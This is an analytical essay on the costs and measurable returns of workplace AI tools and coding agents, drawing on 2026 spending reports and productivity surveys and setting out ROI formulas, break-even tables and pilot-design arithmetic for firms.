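By late April 2026, Uber engineers using the coding agent Claude Code had spent the company's entire AI budget for the year, according to *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026). Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). The same article cites the Ramp AI Index, in which the businesses that use AI most heavily spend around $7,500 per employee per month. That is about $90,000 a year, more than the $79,650 that Forrester's imaginary firm pays for an average employee.

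Individuals have spent far more. One Microsoft employee reportedly used $28,000 of AI in 28 days before the company cracked down (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*), and one person at another business passed $150,000 in a month. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's computing costs far exceeded the cost of its employees. But his team researches deep learning, which needs a lot of computing whether or not anyone uses an agent.

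Some employers had encouraged the spending. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. People who gain status from using tokens will use more of them, whether or not the work is worth the cost. By June, Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) covers all four companies.

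These are extreme cases, mostly from technology companies. In a McKinsey survey covered by TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, 20% of respondents reported cutting back on AI because of operating costs.

Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. The claim about overspending depends on how quickly the firm can stop. Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use after costs passed an approved limit, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). If 1,000 employees each spent $7,500 a month on AI, the firm would spend about $1.7 million a week. Cohen's case against flat caps is stronger, because they stop both the engineer whose agent saves 100 hours a month and the one trying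 to top a leaderboard.

### One employee, two ways of paying

To break even on a monthly bill, an employee has to save

hours = monthly bill ÷ (hourly cost × recapture rate).

At Forrester's hourly rate and recapture rate, an hour saved by an employee is worth $19, so a $30 monthly licence pays for itself after 1.6 hours a month. If the same employee instead gives an agent 100 tasks a month at an assumed $4 each, the bill is $400, and the employee has to save 21 hours a month to cover it. That is nearly 13 minutes per task, after subtracting the time spent checking the result.

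The last column repeats the calculation for an American professional who costs $73 an hour and puts all the saved time to use:

| Monthly bill | Hours to save at $19 | Hours to save at $73 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (seat) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| $400 (100 agent tasks) | 21 | 5.5 |
| $1,500 (Uber's cap) | 79 | 21 |
| $7,500 (heaviest-spending firms) | 395 | 103 |
| $28,000 (Microsoft employee) | 1,474 | 384 |

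An agent can save someone more than the 173 hours in a working month by helping them finish in one month what would otherwise have taken three. To justify $7,500, the professional has to do 276 hours' worth of work in 173 hours, a productivity gain of 60%. That is believable for some engineers. Forrester's employee would have to do 568 hours' worth, more than three times the normal amount, which is not believable for general office work. The table covers only the AI bill, so training and integration are extra costs in every row.

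The type of pricing also affects which tasks are worth giving to the AI. Any task that saves a minute is worth giving to it with a seat, but with usage charges the time saved has to be worth more than the charge for that task. Suppose 40 of the 100 agent tasks save an hour each and the other 60 save five minutes each. The firm gains $855 of useful time for $400 overall, but the 60 small tasks cost $240 and save only $95 of that time. Dropping them raises the monthly gain from $455 to $600.

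### How well do firms know what they spend?

In October 2026, EY published a survey of 100 UK chief executives. Only 14% could see in full and in real time what AI tools cost them, and 32% reported significant gaps in their ability to judge the return, according to Shrini. A firm can calculate a yearly ROI from monthly invoices, so the 14% is less worrying than the 32%. Worldwide, 16% of 1,200 chief executives had detailed, real-time visibility of costs and high confidence in the return, and another 56% had reliable visibility of most costs and reasonable confidence, Neely reports.

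Usage charges seem to cause much of the difficulty. In KPMG (2026), 31% of UK business leaders named limited understanding of usage costs as a key challenge in deploying agents, though only 116 took part. EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior leaders in the US in April and May. *The AI cost reckoning* (Abdein, 2026) reports that 82% of them were concerned about token costs and related expenses, yet 98% said they had seen a positive ROI from AI. If US firms track their costs no better than the chief executives in EY's other survey, many of these leaders must have judged their returns positive without calculating them.

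### Falling prices and rising use

A usage bill is the price per unit of work multiplied by the number of units. If the price falls by a share *d* in a year, the bill still rises whenever use grows by more than

1 ÷ (1 − *d*) − 1.

A 30% fall in price leaves total spending unchanged if use grows by 43%, as does a 50% fall if use doubles. Use is likely to grow rapidly with agents, because an employee can run several at once.

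Token prices may not fall. Landymore argues that AI companies are subsidising tokens to win customers, so today's prices could be the lowest ever, though competition and more efficient models push prices down. A firm that always moves to the newest model may also benefit little from price cuts on older ones, and halving the token price saves nothing if the new agent uses twice as many tokens per task. The cost per finished task is therefore a better basis for a forecast than the price per token.

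The choice of assumptions matters a great deal over three years. For the employee with a $400 monthly bill, before discounting:

| Yearly change in price | Yearly change in use | Three-year bill |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | None | $10,500 |
| −30% | +60% | $16,200 |
| None | +60% | $24,800 |
| +25% | +60% | $33,600 |

The first row, though tempting for a business case, is consistent only if the hours saved also stay flat. Firms that count more benefit each year as staff delegate more work have to use one of the other rows. The benefit from each additional task should also shrink, since people tend to delegate the most suitable tasks first.

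Forrester assumes the licence price will stay at $30 for all three years, but 82% of the leaders in EY's US survey expect per-seat pricing to become less relevant within five years. A firm making a three-year business case could fix the price in the contract for as long as the vendor allows, then estimate its costs for the remaining years if the vendor starts charging by usage.

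## Do firms that adopt AI report higher productivity or profit?

So far, most executives say AI has not changed their firm's productivity. When they measure it by sales per employee, the average gain is well under 1%. Business cases that subtract the cost of AI from the value of the hours it saves predict higher profit, but there is less evidence on profit than on productivity, and most of it is opinion.

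### Pay and hours at Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, law, marketing and software development. Denmark's statistics office could link each answer to official records of the worker's monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. This lets researchers check whether the time savings workers report also appear in payroll data.

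Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But they already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much each group's earnings changed after that date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same method to study customer-support agents.

The study estimated effects close to zero on both earnings and recorded hours, and it rules out average effects larger than 2%. Earnings did not detectably change even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total paid hours also changed little at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to workplaces that didn't. Those hours would have fallen if employers had been using the saved time to cut payroll on any scale.

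A small cashable saving could still have gone undetected. If Danish workers saved about 1.6% of their work hours, as American workers reported in early 2025, and employers had cut the wage bill for every hour saved, the fall would have been within the 2% margin. Savings are probably larger in these occupations, but about 41% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did not promote them, which makes the difference between workplaces harder to detect.

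The study doesn't measure profit, because the company accounts available to the researchers stop in 2022. Its data can't distinguish a firm whose staff produced 5% more for the same pay and hours from one whose staff produced nothing extra.

### What executives say about their own firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had changed the volume of sales per employee over the previous three years, with five possible answers ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. About 89% of executives chose "no impact", and more than 90% saw no impact on the number of employees.

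The researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% across all firms. About 69% of the firms used AI. If the rest gained nothing, the average gain among users was 0.42%.

These averages are rough because the answer choices are broad. Suppose every firm had gained 0.5%. The calculated average would be 0.25% if one executive in ten noticed and chose the small rise, and 0.75% if three in ten did. Few firms could distinguish a 0.5% gain from ordinary fluctuations in sales, so executives who answered "no impact" may often have missed a small gain.

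A survey of US finance executives conducted the same winter found larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on 748 responses, mostly from chief financial officers. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, although the median answer was zero.

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Baslandze and colleagues also asked how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, then subtracted the change in employees from the change in revenue. By that measure, the average productivity gain was 0.6%, much closer to the other survey's result. Executives seem to count faster or better work as higher output per worker even when the firm has not sold more. The remaining gap may reflect differences in the firms surveyed, the answer bands and the period covered.

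Baslandze and colleagues describe the lower figure as measured productivity and suggest that revenue will catch up as better work reaches customers. But both figures are executives' estimates. To estimate the effect on revenue, a finance chief has to guess what the firm would have sold without AI, which is no easier than guessing how many hours AI saved. The executives may also have overestimated the gain in output.

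#### Can a gain of 0.6% pay for the AI?

A small productivity gain can still produce a good ROI if the firm spends little. The median firm in the American survey, with 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026.

If such a firm keeps the same staff and sells 0.6% more, its revenue rises by $276,000. At an assumed contribution margin of 20%, that adds about $55,000 in margin, which covers the $35,000 in AI spending and leaves $20,000 for other costs. That $20,000 covers less than four hours of each employee's time at the US average labor cost of $46.89 an hour, while Forrester allowed 16 hours per user for training and discovery in the first year. If sales rise by only 0.29%, the extra margin is about $27,000, which is less than the AI spending.

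### Why do business surveys report anything from 3% to 37%?

The McKinsey survey that linked large gains to redesigned workflows ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and covered 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. FM Magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. In the same survey, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, according to IT Pro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*.

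McKinsey's 37% is more than three times the share of executives who reported any change in sales per employee to Yotzov and colleagues. McKinsey's sample leans towards large companies, which are more likely to use AI, with 36% of respondents at organisations that have over $1 billion in revenue. Its figure also counts any contribution to profit, however small. The respondents come from all levels of seniority, and many probably don't see the figures needed to judge what AI added to profit.

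A much lower figure, 3%, comes from the research and advisory company Gartner, but press reports conflict on what it measures. In Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026), the headline refers to 3% of companies having "recorded cost savings", while the summary refers to "desired cost savings". TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) first describes the 3% as organisations that exceed their savings targets, then as those that achieve any savings.

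*Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) gives the fullest wording of the 3% figure: 97% of organisations are "unable to achieve desired cost savings through productivity alone". That 97% would include a company that hoped to save $1 million and saved $800,000, and one that met its target partly by cancelling a contract, so the figure is not evidence that 97% of companies save nothing. The article names no survey behind it. The July 2026 survey of 297 heads of human resources that it mentions is for a different finding, that 78% of leaders had no agreement on where AI creates value.

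*Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute of nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. Only 3% of the projects reported a financial result such as lower costs or new revenue. Companies don't have to publish the payoff from each project, so the true share with a financial benefit could be much higher. One success was at Domino's, which now pays $20 to $30 a week for AI agents to track competitors' prices, according to the company that runs the agents. It used to pay an outside consulting team thousands of dollars a month. This saving is cashable, and Domino's can calculate it without estimating how employees spend their time.

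In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives published in January 2026, 56% said they had seen no cost or revenue benefit from AI, according to TechSpot.

| Survey | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Change in sales per employee over three years | 11% reported one |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Change in output per worker in 2025 | 1.8% average, zero median |
| McKinsey | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% reported one |
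| PwC | Any benefit to costs or revenue | 56% reported none |
| Gartner | Desired cost savings from productivity alone | 3% achieved them |

The first two surveys are the most useful for a firm estimating its own return because their researchers publish the questions, recruit senior people who know the accounts, and check that the samples resemble the wider economy. However, none of the five surveys includes a question asking for an ROI figure.

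### Evidence from company accounts and experiments

Yotzov and colleagues matched their British survey to company accounts and found that firms with higher output per employee were more likely to use AI. This may be because productive firms adopt new technology sooner. In Denmark, a firm with twice the productivity of another was 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use. Comparing the accounts of firms that use AI with those of firms that don't would therefore make AI look very profitable, but crediting AI with the whole difference would include an advantage that the firms already had, as with the 9% pay gap among Danish workers.

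Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Eisfeldt and others, who found that firms whose staff do a lot of work suited to AI gained 5% in stock-market value relative to other firms in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Those firms had hardly had time to use it, so the rise reflects what investors expected them to earn and doesn't show whether they went on to earn it.

Better firms adopt AI first, and random assignment avoids this bias. The field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya randomized whole businesses and found no significant average effect on profit. The online retailer's experiments measured sales from one process at a time, not the company's total profit.

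### How large gains on tasks become small gains for firms

A 30% time saving on a task can shrink quickly on the way to a firm's results. If a quarter of the staff use AI, for a fifth of their work, and it cuts the time for that work by 30%, the firm saves

25% × 20% × 30% = 1.5%

of its hours. At a recapture rate of 50%, it gets about 0.75% more useful work. If only half of that work leads to sales, sales per employee rise by less than 0.4%. The inputs are invented, but they show that a small result for the firm is consistent with a large one for the task.

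The American finance executives' answers imply a similar loss, since the gain in revenue per worker was only a third of the gain they reported in output per worker.

#### The productivity J-curve

Firms may also be spending much of the saved time on learning to use AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term "productivity J-curve" for when a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. The time staff spend on training, new procedures and better data will help the firm for years, but accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary expense, so the firm appears to be paying more for the same output.

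Take a firm whose staff save more time with AI each year and spend less time setting it up:

| Year | Time saved | Time spent on training and redesign | Net time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | −2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | +2% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% | +5% |

After two years the firm has gained nothing overall, although it is about to do well. A survey in the first year would record a loss.

Computers followed roughly this path. They were common in American offices by the late 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow said that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth increased in the 1990s.

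The evidence that AI is following the same J-curve is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers about new tasks that chatbots had created. About 26% of the AI-related tasks involved fitting the tools into the workplace. That work should shrink once the systems are running, so it looks like the temporary dip of a J-curve. But another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, which could last as long as the firm uses AI.

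Most firms have also invested too little to be in a deep dip. The median firm in the American survey spent $2,000 on AI in 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, productivity, and work*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" and note that most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. The figures exclude staff time spent reorganising work, so the true investment is larger, though nobody has measured by how much.

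The manager of a failing project can always say that the payoff is still to come. That claim is more believable if set-up time is already falling and the hours saved per user are rising.

### Who keeps the gain?

AI can make a firm more productive without making it more profitable, because customers and employees may get the benefit. Suppose a bookkeeping firm earns a profit of $20 on each tax return, and AI cuts the cost of preparing one by $10. If competitors have the same tools, they may push the price down by $10 too, which would leave the firm's profit at $20.

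| | Profit per return |
|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 |
| With AI, price unchanged | $30 |
| With AI, price $10 lower | $20 |
| Without AI, price $10 lower | $10 |

The firm's accounts show $20 per return both before and after AI. But if competitors would have cut their prices anyway, the right counterfactual is the last row, and AI is worth $10 per return to the firm. A chief executive could therefore be right that profit hasn't risen and still have made a good purchase.

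Lower prices can hide the productivity gain too. If each bookkeeper prepares 9% more returns while the price of a return falls from $120 to $110, revenue per bookkeeper stays about the same. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales volume, which should exclude price changes, but some executives probably thought of revenue.

Little of the gain seems to have gone to employees as pay. In Denmark, 97.7% of chatbot users said the tools had not affected their earnings, which matches the payroll records. They may have benefited through easier work instead. If their output rose, the money from it went to owners, customers or the companies that sell AI.

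That could change if AI skills help people find better jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation by the end of 2024. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. People often change occupation because the new one pays better, so AI may explain little of this rise. Still, a firm that trains its staff to use AI may have to pay more to keep them, and a three-year estimate that holds wages constant would miss this cost.

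### The case for larger gains to come

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues report little effect from AI so far, but they expect it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.3% in the US. They also expect it to reduce employment by 0.7%. UK executives expect a 1.4% cut, with about two-thirds of it coming from hiring fewer people, which can save a firm money without layoffs.

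These forecasts deserve some weight because the same American and British panels have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead with good accuracy. But almost nobody has that kind of experience predicting what AI will add to sales. British executives raised their forecast for AI's effect on productivity from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025, as the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%. Across the four countries, 60% of executives still expect no effect on productivity in the next three years.

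The American finance executives are more optimistic. They expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 1.8% in 2026, three times the gain for 2025, and by more than 2% in the finance sector. In each sector, the forecast is close to the gain in output per worker that they reported for 2025. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue may follow output about a year later. The match is encouraging, but the same people gave both answers in the same questionnaire. Their one-year forecast is also larger than the average three-year forecast in the four-country survey.

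The gains may also come from better products or more customers, which time savings don't measure. Firms that invested in AI for these purposes reported the largest increases in revenue per worker, and cutting costs was among the weaker motives for investing. When a firm uses AI to launch a product it couldn't otherwise have made, its gains aren't limited by how many hours its staff can save.

Firms are using AI more widely. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. FM Magazine reports that the share of large companies scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40%. Yet the share that attributed any profit to AI hardly moved. If the J-curve explains this, that share should start to rise in the next few surveys, as the firms that began scaling agents in 2026 finish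 most of the set-up work.

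## How can a firm build and test its own estimate?

Surveys of other companies can't show what one particular firm will gain from AI. The firm can make its own estimate by starting with its whole payroll and keeping only the part that AI turns into useful extra work:

yearly benefit = staff × share using the tool × share of time saved × share left after checking × share recaptured × annual cost per worker.

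Subtracting all the costs gives the net gain.

### From an $11.2 million claim to a $1.12 million benefit

Suppose a firm has 1,000 office workers who each cost $112,000 a year in pay and benefits. A vendor promises a 10% productivity boost, so an analyst takes 10% of the $112 million payroll and reports a benefit of $11.2 million. That estimate is right only if everyone uses the tool, saves a tenth of all their working time, never has to correct its output and fills every saved hour with useful work.

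In a more modest case, half the staff use the tool and save 5% of their time. Checking and corrections leave 80% of that saving, and half of what is left goes into useful work:

1,000 × 50% × 5% × 80% × 50% × $112,000 = $1,120,000.

The 500 users free up time equal to 25 full-time jobs. Time spent checking reduces this to 20 jobs, of which 10 end up as useful work. If the AI costs $900,000 a year, the net gain is $220,000 and the ROI is 24%.

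| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the tool | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of time saved | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| Share left after checking | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Share recaptured | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Yearly benefit | $0.24 million | $1.12 million | $9.68 million |
| Yearly costs | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| ROI | −74% | 24% | 223% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and a firm should replace them with its own figures as soon as it has any. The $0.9 million cost assumes that the firm buys everyone a licence and spends $900 per person on the licence, training and support. That is close to the $879 per user in the third year of Forrester's Copilot study. The high case adds $2.1 million, mostly for agents billed by use.

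### Evidence for each input

The low figure for the share using the tool is close to the 39% of American workers in the Real-Time Population Survey who said they had used AI for work in the previous week. The high figure is slightly above the 75% of weeks in which people with access used Copilot at the most active firm in Microsoft's trial. The 50% is a guess between the two, and the firm can replace it with data from its own usage logs within a month.

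For time saved, the middle figure matches the 5% that American users report, and the low figure is a little below the 3.8% in the Korean survey. A newer British estimate falls between the two. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 staff who had licences with 2,535 who didn't, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 4.3% of a 37-hour week. The earlier British estimate of 26 minutes was made without a comparison group. But the department gave its licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, took no measurements before the trial and relied on what staff reported, so 19 minutes could still be too high. The high figure, a 15% time saving, is equivalent to an 18% productivity gain, which field experiments have found mainly in jobs where AI helps with most of the work, such as customer support.

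The share of the time saving left after checking has the least evidence behind it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) offers a way to measure it. Staff kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. If they didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose a draft takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 with AI. Six drafts appear to save 240 minutes. But if the user throws one away and writes it by hand, the other five save 200 minutes and the discarded one loses 20, so the actual saving is 180 minutes, or 75% of the apparent saving.

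No study has measured the recapture rate well. The low figure of 25% is within the range that the Korean data allow, and 50% is the consultants' usual placeholder. The high figure comes from Gartner analysts Sallam and Elliot, who assume in *How to Calculate Business Value and Cost for Generative AI Use Cases* (2024) that 20% to 30% of the time saved is lost to a "productivity leak". Their example of a developer who saves an hour and spends ten minutes of it getting coffee illustrates the leak but isn't evidence of its size. They value an office assistant at $7,000 to $16,000 per user per year, compared with $2,240 in the middle case here. Most of the difference comes from their assumption that AI improves productivity by 25% to 59% on documents that take up 30% of a user's time.

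An analyst who takes inputs from published studies can easily apply the same reduction twice. The 1.3 hours a week saved in Microsoft's trial already includes people who ignored the tool, so an analyst using that figure should set the share using the tool to 100%. The American survey's 5% should already allow for the user's own checking. If it does, and colleagues lose no time either, the analyst should set the share left after checking to 100%, which raises the middle case's ROI from 24% to 56%.

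### Which input moves the result most?

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% cut in any of them lowers the benefit by 10%. The inputs that matter most are therefore those the firm is least sure of. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest, including the costs, at their middle values:

| Input changed | ROI at its low value | ROI at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time saved (3% or 15%) | −25% | 273% |
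| Share recaptured (25% or 80%) | −38% | 99% |
| Share using the tool (40% or 80%) | 0% | 99% |
| Share left after checking (70% or 90%) | 9% | 40% |

The share of time saved affects the result most, because its high value is five times its low one. The recapture rate can pull the result furthest below the middle estimate, because its low value is half its middle one. A firm that can afford only one measurement should probably measure how much time its own staff save, unless it already suspects that they have little useful work to fill that time.

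The low and high cases are less likely than any single input in them, because they require all the inputs to be bad or good at once. If each of the four inputs had a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as its low value, and they were unrelated, all four would be that bad only once in 10,000 times. In practice the low case is more likely than that because the inputs are related. For example, people soon stop using a tool that saves them little time or needs constant correction.

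### Break-even analysis

A break-even calculation can also show how far an input can fall before the return disappears. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to calculate this point, which they call a switching value, for any public project they recommend.

The middle case only breaks even if the share using the tool falls from 50% to 40%, the time saved from 5% to 4%, the share left after checking from 80% to 64%, or the recapture rate from 50% to 40%. If the share of staff using the tool and the recapture rate both fall to 45%, the benefit is $907,000 and almost all of the return is gone.

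The same method gives the hours each user has to save. With Forrester's value of $19 for a saved hour, covering all the costs takes far more than the 1.6 hours a month that cover the licence:

| Costs to cover | Monthly cost per user | Hours to save per month |
|---|---|---|
| Licence alone | $30 | 1.6 |
| All third-year costs, 10,000 users | $73 | 3.9 |
| All second-year costs, 6,000 users | $82 | 4.3 |
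| Set-up and all first-year costs, 3,000 users | $165 | 8.7 |

Forrester assumes the same nine hours in each year. If only time savings are counted, its hypothetical firm has plenty of room for error by the third year but almost none in the first.

The UK government also makes its officials correct for optimism by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. They are supposed to base the correction on how wrong their organisation's past forecasts were. Suppose the firm's last ten software purchases delivered, on average, 70% of the forecast benefit and cost 20% more than planned. Applying those errors to the middle case gives a benefit of $784,000, costs of $1.08 million and an ROI of −27%. An analyst who has already chosen cautious inputs shouldn't apply the full correction.

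### Designing a pilot

A pilot needs a control group that differs from the users only in not having the tool. This is fairly easy to arrange with software, because the firm can switch access on or off for each person. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) describes several ways to do it. The firm can choose at random who gets a licence. If it plans to give everyone access anyway, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare the early group with the people still waiting. If everyone already has the tool, it can offer training and reminders to a random half, though this works only if they make people use the tool more.

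The control group should keep whatever tools its members would have if the firm didn't buy the licence. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after its trial of the paid version. A fair repeat of that trial would compare the paid version with the free one.

Before anyone gets access, the firm should record several weeks of results for both groups. This baseline shows whether the groups started out alike and makes the later comparison more precise. The results should be things the firm sells or pays for, such as claims settled, invoices processed, overtime or contractors' hours.

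A hypothetical trial in the British guidance shows why measuring time alone isn't enough. Civil servants with an AI tool take 3 hours and 15 minutes to write a briefing note, and those without it take 4 hours and 55 minutes, so the tool saves 34% of the time. But people in both groups write about five notes each. The tool has freed more than eight hours per person without increasing the number of notes, and a firm with that result would still have to find out how its staff used those hours.

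The trial also needs a check on quality. In the British example, an independent expert scores a random sample of notes without knowing which used AI. In a real trial, the Department for Business and Trade watched people do set tasks and found that Copilot users made slides over seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the observed tasks also contradicted staff diaries, which had suggested a time saving on data analysis in Excel. Only 11 people did the observed tasks, so the results are a reason to be cautious about diaries, not a measure of how good Copilot is at spreadsheets.

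### How many people does the pilot need?

Some employees produce much more than others, and in a small pilot those differences can hide the effect of the tool. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

people per group = 15.7 × (*σ* ÷ *δ*)².

Here *δ* is the smallest effect the firm wants to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of output between workers, both as percentages of average output. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect to 5% when the tool has none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *δ*.

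Suppose output has a standard deviation of 30%, which the firm can check against its own records. Detecting a 3% effect would then require 15.7 × (30 ÷ 3)² = 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 in total.

Measuring each person's output before the pilot reduces the sample the firm needs, because much of the difference between workers existed before the pilot. If *r* is the correlation between each person's output before and during the pilot, the firm can multiply the required sample size by 1 − *r*². Each group then needs 565 people at a correlation of 0.8, or about 300 at 0.9. The illustrative firm could split its 1,000 staff into two groups of 500 and, at a correlation of 0.8, detect an effect of about 3.2%.

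A firm might have to randomise whole teams, so that people with the tool don't do work for colleagues without it. That takes a larger sample, because members of a team tend to have similar results. If 5% of the variation in output is between teams of ten, the pilot needs 45% more people than if the firm randomised individuals.

The middle case predicts a gain of only 1%, or ten extra jobs' worth of work from 1,000 people, and the firm breaks even at 0.8%. Detecting a 1% gain reliably would take nine times as many people as detecting 3%. If the pilot with 500 people in each group found a gain of exactly 1%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.2% to 3.2%, or from a loss of $1.4 million a year to a gain of $3.6 million. That result would rule out the vendor's $11.2 million but wouldn't show whether the tool is worth $0.9 million.

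The firm can learn more by measuring the links in the chain separately. Usage logs show almost exactly what share of workers use the tool. Effects on single tasks are large enough to detect in a small trial. If the standard deviation of completion times is 60% of the mean, 63 people per group are enough to detect a time saving of 30%. The firm can also run the pilot where it expects the biggest effect and can count output easily, such as in a support team. The main unknown is then the recapture rate, which managers can narrow down by asking what work got done that wouldn't have been done otherwise.

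### Measuring again after the novelty fades

People may use a new tool more in the first weeks because they are curious, or get less out of it because they are still learning, so the firm should compare the groups again once habits have settled. Six months is a reasonable guess for when that happens.

This works only if some people still don't have the tool. A firm that can't keep half its staff waiting could withhold the tool from a random 100 of its 1,000 employees, but comparing 900 people with 100 would detect only effects of about 5% or more. The firm should also record which AI model people are using, because the vendor may replace it during the test, and a result that combines two models may not describe either one well.

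### A smaller test for a smaller firm

A firm with a dozen employees can randomise days instead of people. In the British guidance's example, 12 officers check grant applications for 20 working days, and a random half use the AI tool each day. That gives 120 officer-days with the tool and 120 without (the guidance counts 60 of each, apparently by mistake). Each officer works both with and without the tool, so differences between fast and slow workers largely cancel out.

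If one officer's output varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20%, this test can detect an effect of about 7%. Detecting an effect of 3% would take around 23 weeks. The firm could also randomise by application, showing the AI's results for some and not for others. Either way, people have to keep switching between two ways of working, which may confuse them and make the tool look worse than it would in steady use. Neither test suits a tool whose benefit builds up over weeks.

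Even this is too much evaluation for five people with $30-a-month licences. The licences cost $1,800 a year, the same as 30 hours of an employee's time at $60 an hour, so a careful evaluation could easily cost more than the tool. The owner can instead work out the break-even hours, ask each person after three months which work the tool has replaced or added, and cancel the licences of those who can't name any.

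### Reporting the result

A report to management should separate money the firm no longer spends from time its employees have gained. British government departments already have to do this. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) calls a saving "cash releasing" if it can directly reduce spending, and "non-cash releasing" if it has a monetary value but leaves the budget unchanged. The Cabinet Office reported £3.4 billion in cash-releasing savings and £1.0 billion in non-cash-releasing savings for 2021–22, according to the National Audit Office's *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023).

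Headlines can easily obscure the difference between estimated value and cashable savings. The technology news site Verdict noted that none of the roughly £50 million of value in the UK government's Copilot trial was a cashable saving, although the licences for 20,000 people would normally cost just over £5.5 million a year in cash.

In the Treasury's example, an IT system lets ten employees answer 150 customer queries an hour instead of 100. If the department keeps all ten, it answers 50 more queries an hour for the same money, which is a non-cash-releasing benefit. It could instead answer 100 queries an hour with between six and seven people and cut its budget. It can't report both the extra queries and the lower wage bill.

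#### Counting each hour once

A company can make the same mistake with sales. Suppose AI frees 100 hours that cost $40 each, and staff use them to prepare 100 tax returns with a contribution margin of $100 each. If the firm couldn't have hired anyone to do them, the benefit is $10,000. Adding $4,000 for the time saved gives $14,000 and counts every hour twice. The safest method is a list in which each block of freed time has only one use. For the middle case it might look like this:

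| What happened to the time | Full-time jobs' worth | Value | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced three people who left | 3 | $336,000 | Cashable saving |
| Went into other useful work | 7 | $784,000 | Freed time |
| No known use | 10 | $0 | Not a benefit |

The total is still $1.12 million and the ROI still 24%, but only $336,000 of the total is lower spending. If 45% of the $900,000 in costs is the value of employees' time in training, as in the third year of Forrester's study, the other costs are about $490,000. The firm's spending therefore rises by roughly $155,000 a year. For the tool to pay for itself in cash, the firm would have to leave five vacancies unfilled instead of three.

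Profit from extra sales needs its own line in the estimate, separate from savings. The Treasury's framework doesn't treat higher income from fees as a saving, because spending hasn't fallen. The extra margin is still a real gain for a company, but unlike the saving from a cancelled contract, it depends on customers buying more.

#### Comparing with and without

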